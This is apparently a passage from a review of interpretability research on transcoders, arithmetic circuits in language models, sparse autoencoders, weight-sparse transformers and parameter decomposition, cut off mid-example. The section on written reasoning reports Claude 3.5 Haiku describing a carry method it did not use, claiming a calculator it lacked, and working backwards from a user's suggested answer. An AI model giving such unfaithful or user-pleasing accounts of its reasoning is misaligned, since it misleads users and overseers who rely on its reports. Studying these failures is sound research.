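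Goodfire compared a graph with the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 Small, which completes a range of years with a later year. Earlier work had found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress those before it. Some transcoder features instead promoted large numbers whatever the starting year, so they could favour 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another had an effect only for starting years between 06 and 14. According to the joint report, this narrowness probably comes from training transcoders to be sparse, and transcoders can also break up geometric structure, such as the helix that other researchers have found in language models' representations of numbers. The many narrow rules in a graph may therefore come partly from the transcoders rather than the model, even if the graph's error nodes are small.

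## Algorithms, heuristics and how language models calculate

The narrow rules in attribution graphs may come partly from transcoders, but researchers have found similar rules in the original neurons of language models. Most of this work is on arithmetic, where anyone can check the answer and there are several quite different ways to reach it.

An algorithm is a procedure that uses the same steps to find the answer for every input of a given kind, as column addition does. A heuristic is a simple rule that maps a pattern in the input to a set of favoured outputs and is right only in some cases. "If both numbers are even, favour even answers" is a heuristic for addition. Three tests help to tell an algorithm from a collection of heuristics:

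- Unseen cases: an algorithm also works on inputs that played no part in training. A driver who has memorised "left at the church" gets lost when a street is closed, while a driver with a map finds another route.
- Shared intermediate steps: an algorithm produces intermediate results, such as a carried 1, and later steps use them in the same way whatever the original numbers were. Changing an intermediate result should change the answer predictably.
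- Length of description: column addition takes the same few sentences for numbers of three digits or 300, but a list of heuristics gets longer as the numbers do.

### A network with a clean algorithm

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 113, keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The main network had one layer and trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all the training pairs right but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it got nearly all the others right too, a delayed improvement called grokking.

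The network treats numbers as angles, so that adding two numbers means adding two rotations. For a frequency $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, it turns the inputs $a$ and $b$ into the angles $\theta = w_k a$ and $\varphi = w_k b$, then combines their sines and cosines:

$$\cos(\theta + \varphi) = \cos\theta\,\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\,\sin\varphi$$

It does the same for the sine of the sum, then gives every possible answer $c$ the score

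$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight of each frequency. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only at the right answer, but a single frequency barely separates it from some wrong ones. With $k = 14$, an answer that is 8 too high still scores 0.998. The network uses five frequencies, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have a weight of 1, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is 8 too high scores only about 1.4.

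This formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's logits. When Nanda and colleagues used the formula's logits instead of the network's own, the loss on unseen pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The unexplained 5% therefore made the network slightly worse at its task. Removing the five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved performance. The network passes all three tests for an algorithm. It built up the algorithm gradually while relying on memorised answers, and its accuracy on unseen pairs jumped when a penalty on large weights removed the memorised part.

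Networks can learn modular addition in different ways. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that changing the training settings produced different circuits. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses mathematically how training turns random starting weights into wave patterns in two-layer networks. Each explanation can be short, but researchers have to check which one fits a given network.

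### Thousands of narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for an arithmetic algorithm in four general-purpose language models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The prompts were bare problems such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers from 0 to 300 and an answer that fits in one token. To find the circuit that does the arithmetic, the team replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from a problem with a different answer, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed.

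In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, and feed-forward layers in the second half of the model produce the answer there. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction or division, while multiplication needed 20. The circuit's average faithfulness was 0.96. This score compares the correct answer's logit with the highest logit and rescales the result, so it does not measure the share of problems solved. Before rescaling, a circuit that gave the correct answer a logit of 19 and a wrong one 20 would score 0.95 despite answering incorrectly.

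About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. That makes 3,200 neurons over 16 layers for each operation, and any two operations shared on average 54% of their combined neurons. The team plotted when each neuron was active and found five types of heuristic:

| Type | Example of what activates the neuron |
|---|---|
| Range | The result is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | The second number leaves 2 when divided by 5 |
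| Digit pattern | The result has a 6 in the tens place |
| Identical numbers | Both numbers are the same |
| Several results | The result of a division is 4, 5 or 7 |

Some neurons directly raise the logits of matching answers. Others respond to only one of the two numbers and pass on information that later layers use.

An automatic procedure matched 91% of the neurons to at least one heuristic. It counted a match if the heuristic covered at least 60% of the problems that most activated the neuron. This threshold is easier to meet for broad heuristics than for narrow ones. Half of all problems have an even first number, so the heuristic "the first number is even" would cover about 50% of the top problems even for a neuron that responded at random.

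Removing neurons gave stronger evidence. When Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons of one heuristic, accuracy on the problems it covers fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and fell less on other problems. Removing neurons from several heuristics that apply to a problem did much more damage than removing the same number from heuristics that do not apply to it. But these results do not show that the neurons work independently, because removing parts of an algorithm would also cause failures.

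In a comparison of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, more heuristic neurons applied to the problems the model got wrong, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of heuristics. But together these neurons raised the correct answer's logit slightly less than on the problems it got right.

The heuristics also developed gradually. Nikankin and colleagues examined checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B saved between training steps 23,000 and 143,000. On average, the heuristics that lasted until the end of training accounted for 79% of the effect of all the heuristics present at each checkpoint. Removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, so the team found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method.

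### How partly right rules pick one answer

The problem 226 − 68 = 158 shows how such rules can produce an exact answer. Suppose five rules are active, and each adds one vote to every answer that fits it. One rule, that the answer lies between 150 and 180, comes from a real neuron in Llama3-8B. The other four are invented, and one of those is wrong.

| Rule | 148 | 156 | 158 | 159 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
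| Between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Between 130 and 160 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Even | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ends in 9 (mistaken) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Only 158 gets more than three votes, although no single rule identifies it. The rule for even answers matters even though every number ending in 8 is even, because without it the mistaken rule would leave 159 tied with 158. In the real model, the votes are increases in logits and vary in size.

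### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a very different conclusion about GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They studied sums of numbers from 0 to 99 and found that the models represent each number $a$ roughly as

$$\text{helix}(a) = C\,\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\Big]^{\top}, \qquad T = 2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 100$$

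where $C$ is a fitted matrix. The first entry grows steadily with the number, while each sine and cosine pair goes round a circle once every $T$ numbers. With a single circle, this would be an ordinary helix, like a coiled spring.

To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, then pasted in the helix for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the correct answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's real activation and 6.13 for the nine largest principal components, which have as many dimensions as the helix. For multiplying by 1.5, however, the helix raised it by only 5.16, compared with 6.65 for the principal components and 7.86 for the real activation. The helix therefore captures most of the information GPT-J uses for addition but misses some that it uses for other calculations.

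Their proposed algorithm resembles the one in Nanda's network. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for both numbers to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and later layers convert that into an answer. The pair suspect that the model combines the two helices using the trigonometric identity above, but they could not isolate this crucial step and found only which layers perform it. This kind of residue consists of components researchers have found but cannot fully describe.

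The helix and the heuristics may partly describe the same neurons. Suppose a neuron's activity follows a wave with a period of 10 that peaks at 14. Its activity is 1 for sums ending in 4 and 0.81 for sums ending in 3 or 5, so it appears to follow a rule about the last digit. If the wave has a period of 100 and also peaks at 14, the activity stays above one half for sums up to 30 and from 98 to 130, so the neuron appears to follow a rule about ranges. Listing such neurons one by one produces a long catalogue, but they belong to a family of waves that one formula can describe. Nikankin and colleagues accept that waves matter for addition but consider them only part of a more complex mechanism.

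### The same addition for numbers and months

An intermediate result that different tasks share would be better evidence of an algorithm. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, looked for one in Llama-3.1-8B by asking questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months as a circle and could find the answer by moving six places round.

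The team located a small part of the residual stream that holds the sum and copied it between prompts. Copying it from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Such transfers gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. Copying from a question about months into an addition problem produced the predicted sum or that sum plus 100 in over 60% of cases, and never a month. Even when the model had answered the question about months wrongly, the copied activations gave the right sum 63% of the time. For "twenty months after October", the model could work out 30 and then fail to convert it to June.

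Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* traces much of a language model's addition to 28 neurons in one feed-forward layer, 0.2% of that layer. Removing them reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the layer's other neurons reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group computes the sum's remainder when divided by its period. In the paper's example, 6 + 8, the remainder is 0 for period 2 and 4 for periods 5 and 10. These remainders determine the last digit, and the longer periods help to determine the rest. Removing the two neurons that distinguish odd from even sums shifted probability to neighbouring answers.

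This description is short and passes the test of shared intermediate steps. But to change the model's answers by setting the circles directly, the team had to make them ten times their natural size. Goodfire calls the account compelling but incomplete. Feucht and colleagues also did not work out how the model converts 14 to February.

Lindsey and colleagues found a different mixture of methods in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, the attribution graph contains one path that estimates a sum near 92 and another that works out the last digit. The second path uses a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which leads to a feature for answers ending in 5. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described adding the ones and carrying the 1, which does not match the graph.

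A model can use a narrow arithmetic rule in a wide range of contexts. Claude's feature for adding 6 and 9 resembles one entry in a memorised table, but it is also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the team replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

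Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether the same neurons handle arithmetic written as symbols, Python code and word problems. In three Llama models, they found a core of important neurons common to all three formats. For problems that a model solved in one format but not another, they copied these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. In Llama-3-8B, this corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. However, the copied activations come from layers where the answer itself is forming, so these neurons could carry the answer without having calculated it, which weakens the evidence that the formats share a calculation.

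The neurons' apparent roles varied more across formats than the set of neurons did. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons matched exactly the same types of heuristic in all three formats. Accuracy also varied. On multiplication problems with answers below 1,000, Llama-3-8B answered 75% correctly in symbols, 97% in code and 65% in words. Sharing neurons across formats therefore does not guarantee equal accuracy on the same numbers.

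### Digits that shortcuts miss

In *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that models learn shortcuts that predict one output digit from a few input digits, starting with the simplest. In multiplication of longer numbers, models quickly learned the first and last digits of the answer but struggled with the middle ones.

The product 312 × 214 = 66,768 shows why. The last digit depends only on 2 × 4 = 8. The first digit can often be guessed from the leading digits, here 3 × 2 = 6. The hundreds digit comes from

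$$3 \times 4 + 1 \times 1 + 2 \times 2 = 17$$

which gives a 7 and a carried 1. This calculation uses all six input digits, and with other numbers it would also need a carry from the tens.

Deng and colleagues found that accuracy on each digit closely followed the quality of the simplest available shortcuts. This pattern fits their theory but isn't enough to confirm it, because a network learning column multiplication would probably also be least accurate on the middle digits, which take the most steps.

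### What a list of rules explains

Heuristics can also give perfect results. Nikankin and colleagues cite a study which found that a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello uses many heuristics. In Othello, a player may place a disc on an empty square if this traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. Someone could write a separate rule for each combination of starting square, direction and number of trapped discs. An eight-by-eight board needs at most 1,036 such rules, which together identify every legal move in any position. Good performance on unseen positions therefore cannot show whether a network uses one general procedure or a complete list of narrow ones.

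The findings give some support to both sides of the dispute about reducibility. Researchers can locate and describe heuristics, and remove them with roughly predictable effects, which supports the idea of explaining networks by their parts. But an explanation that lists the heuristics may be very long. For one operation in Llama3-8B, the list would cover 3,200 neurons, and 9% of the entries would have no description.

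Such a list is easier to use because the heuristics' direct effects add up. If two neurons both raise the logit of 158, their combined direct effect is the sum of the two, so a reader does not need a separate explanation for each of the five million possible pairs. This is evidence for what the critics' first premise says about many weak contributions, but not for what it says about interactions. Neurons that affect the answer only through later layers are harder to analyze by adding effects. Grouping neurons into families, such as waves of the same period, could also shorten the list.

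One objection to calling a network a collection of heuristics is that the description fits almost anything. Every logic gate in a computer follows a simple rule, but no one could tell from a list of gates that the computer was playing chess. The description is informative only if it limits how many rules there are or how they combine. In the experiments on months, activations from "6 + 8 =" make the model answer "February". A catalogue of the inputs that activate each neuron would not by itself predict this, because the prediction also requires knowing that the neurons jointly represent a sum and that later layers convert it into a month.

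### When a model writes out its steps

The studies of Llama, GPT-J and Pythia mostly concern answers that a model gives at once, in a single pass for a single token. A model that writes out its reasoning can spread a calculation over many passes. For 312 × 214, it can write

$$312 \times 4 = 1{,}248, \qquad 312 \times 10 = 3{,}120, \qquad 312 \times 200 = 62{,}400$$

and then add the three results to get 66,768. Later passes can read the earlier results from the text, so no single pass has to work out the whole product. A model whose individual passes use only heuristics could in this way carry out a general algorithm. It would still need reliable heuristics, because if each of 20 steps is right 99% of the time and any mistake spoils the answer, the final answer is right only about 82% of the time.

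Written steps also give researchers a readable explanation, but it may be false. Lindsey and colleagues compared written reasoning with attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the square root of 0.64, the graph showed the model working out the square root of 64, consistent with its written reasoning. For the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot calculate directly, it wrote that it was using a calculator. It had no calculator, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation.

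In another version of the cosine problem, the user suggested a final answer of 4. The model's next step would be to multiply the cosine by 5, so it worked backwards by dividing 4 by 5 and reported a cosine of 0.8. Changing the suggested answer changed the reasoning to match, whereas in the square root problem the model kept to the correct result. The graph did not show why the model used the suggestion, because the method does not trace what directs attention.

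## Better dictionaries and networks trained to be sparse

Part of the residue left by sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and attribution graphs comes from the tools themselves, so better tools should leave less of it. Researchers have redesigned the dictionaries and have also trained networks that should need less disentangling.

### New activation rules

The original SAE design penalises the sum of the encoder's numbers, which makes all of them too small. Suppose a feature is present with strength 5, the dictionary has exactly the right direction for it, and the penalty is 1 per unit of activation. The loss is lowest for the value $a$ that minimises

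$$(5-a)^2 + a$$

which is 4.5. The missing 0.5 is residue, even though the dictionary lacks nothing. TopK SAEs avoid this by keeping the $k$ largest numbers for each token and leaving their size alone. BatchTopK keeps the largest numbers across a whole batch of tokens, so complicated tokens can use more directions than simple ones. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each direction. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity.

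Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared these designs on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 directions in each dictionary:

| Design | Active directions | Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on the sum | 62 | 0.167 |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.124 |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.116 |
| TopK | 64 | 0.108 |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.108 |

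Switching from ReLU to TopK removes about a third of the error, about as much as OpenAI removed on GPT-4 by making the dictionary 128 times larger. None of the later designs improves on TopK here. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. With fewer than 100 active directions, BatchTopK preserved the model's predictions best and ReLU worst. Between 100 and 500, most designs did about equally well.

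Published error figures can still be misleadingly low. Delisle and Tan found that in Gemma Scope 2, a recent open collection of SAEs, the error outside the dominant direction was about 2.1 times the total.

Some of the error comes from the encoder. *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (Google DeepMind, 2024) kept each SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with a slower search for the best combination of directions. This preserved more of the model's performance at the same sparsity. The best dictionary came from an SAE trained with 99 active directions, even when the search could use far fewer. But Engels and colleagues gained little from a similar search, so the encoder is probably not the main problem.

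Researchers can also change the SAE's training objective. Squared error penalises errors in every part of an activation equally, whether or not later layers use that part. In 2024, Braun and colleagues tried end-to-end training, which runs the rest of the model on the rebuilt activations and minimises the KL divergence from the original predictions. Errors that don't affect later layers then add nothing to the loss. An SAE trained this way could have a higher FVU than an ordinary one and still distort the model's predictions less. It could also reproduce those predictions through different computations from the original model's.

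### Nested dictionaries

Rewarding sparsity can make features worse without increasing the reconstruction error. Suppose the activation for the token "lion" is $g + l$, where $g$ means "starts with L" and $l$ means "lion". Reconstructing it takes two active directions. If the dictionary replaces $l$ with a combined direction $g + l$, it needs only one, and the error is still zero. But the "starts with L" direction no longer activates on "lion", so anyone who assumes it activates on every word starting with L will be wrong. Researchers call this feature absorption.

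Matryoshka SAEs, named after nested Russian dolls, are meant to prevent absorption. They are trained to rebuild each activation using only the first part of the dictionary, then a larger part, and so on. A small first part has little room for a "lion" direction, so the general direction has to cover lions too.

Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs were mediocre at reconstructing activations but did best on five of eight measures at ordinary levels of sparsity. These measures included absorption and whether researchers could change one fact about a city in the model without changing others. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better, but absorption got worse in nearly every design. A better trade-off between sparsity and fidelity therefore did not reliably improve the other measures.

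Some of those measures are unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six evaluations from SAEBench. Two of them test whether removing a few directions removes one concept and spares others. When the tests removed 500 directions, both scores fell during training, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. On one setting of these tests, five scores for the same SAE had a standard deviation of 23% of their average. Matryoshka SAEs had done well on both tests, so the evidence for their advantage is weaker than it seemed.

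Noise could also explain why the measures disagree. Chanin found an average rank correlation between measures of 0.44 across four very different SAEs, but only 0.08 across four similar ones.

Artificial data gives clearer evidence that an SAE can have low reconstruction error without learning good features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) trained SAEs on artificial activations made from known features. One design, which picks directions one after another, improved its reconstruction by exploiting the overlap between features, without learning the true ones.

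### Transcoders and known neurons

Transcoders have a harder task than SAEs, because they do not see the output they have to produce. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, made the task easier by adding a skip connection, a linear map that bypasses the sparse features:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1x + b_1) + W_{skip}\,x + b_2$$

They inserted SAEs and transcoders of the same size and sparsity into language models and measured the rise in loss:

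| Model | Active directions | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 1.50% | not tested | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 1.60% | not tested | 0.53% |

Plain transcoders did more damage than SAEs, and skip transcoders did less. Skip transcoder features were also easier to describe. Using only a written description, a language model could tell which passages activated a feature 79% to 81% of the time, compared with 67% to 76% for SAE features. But the skip connection, a matrix of about 590,000 numbers in Pythia-160M, has no description, and Paulo and colleagues left its analysis to future work. Some of the improvement may therefore come from moving computation out of the error and into this unexplained component.

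To test whether either tool recovers a network's real parts, researchers need a network whose parts they know. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer language model on children's stories. Each of its feed-forward layers has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can contribute on any token. The layer's output is therefore a sum of eight known directions, which is the structure an SAE assumes.

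The team gave an SAE and a transcoder the correct dictionary size and sparsity. The SAE's normalised error was 3.8% and the transcoder's was 1%. For each true direction, the team found the closest learned one. The average cosine between the two was 0.47 (about 62 degrees) for the SAE and 0.71 for the transcoder, while random directions would give about 0.24. An SAE can therefore explain 96% of the variance with mostly the wrong directions, even when the right ones exist and fit its assumptions.

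### Dictionaries that disagree

In ordinary networks nobody knows the true directions, but researchers can train the same SAE twice and compare the results. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the same activations in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They paired the directions in one SAE with those in the other to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors were both paired with the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

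By this standard, two SAEs for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two larger ones for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Among nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Many of these unshared features were easy to describe, so a convincing description does not show that a feature is one of the network's real parts.

SAEs trained from different starting weights learn different sets of features, which should not happen if they simply uncover a network's real parts. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. Real parts might still exist, with each run finding a different selection of them. Larger dictionaries agreed less across runs, which is some evidence against this explanation, since larger selections would be expected to overlap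 more. The evidence is not decisive, because larger dictionaries also include rarer features, which depend more on chance.

SAEs also reach low reconstruction error long before their dictionaries stabilize. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens with ones trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was already close to the full-data result at 25 million tokens. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, however, only 2% of features closely matched the full-data SAE at 5 million tokens, and only 29% did at 50 million.

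Gerasimov and colleagues partly answer this. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and compared only the decoder directions, which is a looser test. About 52% of the features recurred in nearly every run, and about 10% in almost none. Removing unstable features did much less damage than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features also spanned largely the same subspace in every run.

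An example in three dimensions shows how features can differ while their subspace stays the same. One dictionary has directions along the three axes, and another has

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2,\,2,\,-1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2,\,-1,\,2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1,\,2,\,2)$$

If both dictionaries also contain the opposite directions, each can rebuild every point exactly with at most three active directions. But the highest cosine between a direction in one dictionary and a direction in the other is 0.67, so they have no features in common at a threshold of 0.7.

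This shows that the disagreement need not be noise, but it does not identify the directions the network uses, which are needed to describe a circuit. The recurring subspace is also large, with an effective dimension about 60% that of the residual stream. A control with an untrained GPT-2 gives stronger evidence that SAEs find something real. Few features recurred between runs in the control, although automatic descriptions of them could still score well.

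Some of the disagreement is an artefact of the SAE. In five models, Delisle and Tan found that 47% to 63% of the whole dictionary recurred across runs, but only 5% to 11% of the 50 most important features did, because each run rebuilt the dominant direction from a different set of features. In GPT-2, a small penalty on the size of activations raised the top-50 figure from 6% to 95% and barely changed the error. But even after correction for the dominant direction, only 44% to 68% of the whole dictionary recurred.

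The ReLU SAE reconstructs worst but has the most reproducible features. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, 0.3% of its features were unstable, against 9.8% for TopK. Choosing between the two by residue alone would therefore favour TopK, the less reproducible dictionary.

### Training with almost all weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers at OpenAI to be less tangled, rather than disentangling a finished network. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They kept all the weights at first and then gradually fewer, down to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

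The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the team searched for the smallest circuit that still did the task well, fixing everything else at its average activation. The sparse models' circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as the circuits of dense models with the same overall loss.

One circuit, with 12 nodes and nine connections, determines whether a piece of text in the code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. An early layer produces one signal that indicates the opening quotation mark and another that gives its type. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second.

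Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. If each open bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0, a nested list with two open brackets in ten tokens averages 0.2. With two in 100 tokens, it averages 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 for a flat list with one in ten. This explanation predicts that the model will make mistakes on long nested lists, and the full model did.

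For this simplicity, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable dense ones, and Gao and colleagues have not scaled them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. Making a model larger without adding nonzero weights improves both its capability and its circuits, but they still do not expect sparse models to match the most capable models.

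Limiting how many neurons are active may be more efficient. Korznikov and colleagues' model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as a dense model with the same loss. On 14 of 15 further prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons gave the model's answer at least 95% of its original probability, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. But these circuits leave out the attention layers. In the example the team studied most closely, the answer kept 20% of its original probability after the circuit was removed, so neurons outside the circuit could also contribute to the answer.

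### Small circuits that may be wrong

A circuit can be small and readable without being what the network uses. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on stories and mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits. But the circuit search also found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did a nonsense task with over 95% accuracy, writing "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. The equivalent circuit for "she" and "he" needed about ten nodes.

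A more worrying result came from sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". If the two names always differ in gender, a circuit can choose the pronoun using the first name's gender or the opposite of the second's. The full model was also right on 81% of sentences in which both names had the same gender, so it could not have been relying on the second name. Many of the circuits did rely on the second name, and they failed on nearly all of the same-gender sentences.

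Drori blames the search for circuits, not sparse training, and notes that setting the discarded nodes to zero instead of their average may have made the problem worse. A commenter suggested ablating the set of discarded nodes that does the most damage, since a search can otherwise pick ablations whose errors happen to cancel.

Another way to test sparse networks is to explain their weights one at a time. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, had a language model describe when each weight matters. To pass, a description had to cover at most half of the text but account for at least 75% of the effect of removing the weight. Restoring the weight only where the description did not apply could recover at most 25% of that effect. On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model reliably passed. In Drori's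 models, the figures were 9.6% for a sparse model and 1.5% for a dense one with the same architecture. Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights still have no short description of this kind.

### From sparse networks to dense ones

Simple circuits in sparse networks do not show that ordinary networks work the same way. The bracket circuit offers some evidence that they do, because dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists. These models may average over the text as the circuit does, but other methods could lead to the same mistakes.

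Gao and colleagues tried to connect sparse and dense networks by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at every layer. The training rewarded combinations of the two models for matching the dense model's predictions. The team then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

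These tests show that the two models share some information in a form the bridges can translate. They are weaker evidence that both models compute the answer the same way, because researchers can also change a model's behaviour without knowing any of its circuits, by using a direction found from a pair of contrasting prompts.

Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer to imitate one of their sparse layers. Each dense neuron ended up mixing about 150 sparse ones. A dense layer can therefore be a compressed version of a sparse one, as the superposition hypothesis holds. This doesn't establish whether ordinary training produces such layers, because here the sparse layer came first.

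Even a perfect list of features might not make a dense network's connections as clear as a sparse one's. The features far outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream that connects them, so their connections overlap. A 2026 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes the resulting interference weights, which seem to link features but do nothing useful and may do harm. Removing weights after training may not solve this. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning a vision transformer made its weights, but not its computation, more modular.

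Gao and colleagues suggest saving computation by training bridged sparse models only on a narrow range of text, such as examples of deception.

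## Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Researchers who train a sparse network are explaining a different network from the one people already use. Another approach keeps the existing network and splits its weights, not its activations, into components.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and transcoders are small networks, usually with far wider layers than the original and often with a different nonlinear function. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue that these differences cause part of the trouble. The substitute can compute things that the original layer cannot, so it may reach the same outputs in a different way. It is also hard to tell which original weights a feature corresponds to, and therefore what editing those weights would do.

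If part of a network passes on two numbers unchanged, a transcoder can always become sparser by adding narrower features, one for every direction in which the pair might point. The weight matrix cannot be split into ever more components in this way, because the components have to add up to the matrix.

### Attributions, then random ablation

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. Its components should add up to the network's weights, as few as possible should be needed on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. Dividing a network into neurons meets the first requirement but gives a long description full of polysemantic parts. The paper's example of a better component is the knowledge that the sky is blue, which might involve many neurons in several layers. Removing the weights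 that store this fact should change the output only when the network uses it.

For each input, the method used gradients to estimate how much each component influenced the output, then trained the $k$ most influential ones to reproduce that output. In a toy network that stored five features in two dimensions, the method found the right directions almost exactly, but the components were about 10% too short. The method was also computationally demanding, because every component was as large as the whole network. Its results depended heavily on $k$.

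In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) used much smaller components and replaced the gradient estimates with random ablations. On the same kind of toy network, their method got the lengths right to within about 3%. It also contradicted the first method's result on a network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. The first method had divided the output weights into 100 components, roughly one per function. The new one found 50 pieces that always work together and so form a single component. The team concluded that the first answer was wrong because $k$ was badly chosen. They had not known beforehand which answer to expect, even in a network this small.

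*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) questions whether this toy network computes in superposition. If it doesn't, success on the network is weaker evidence that the method can handle superposition in language models. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) tried random ablation on GPT-2 Small with only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and one about Tiger Woods. It warns that when a decomposition covers so little of a model, training can add new computation to the unused components.

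### How the adversarial version works

The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition, divides each weight matrix $W$ into pieces that each read one direction and write one direction:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

A piece measures how far the incoming activation points along $v_c$ and outputs that multiple of $u_c$. Mathematicians call such a piece a rank-one matrix. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. For example, this matrix stores three features in two dimensions:

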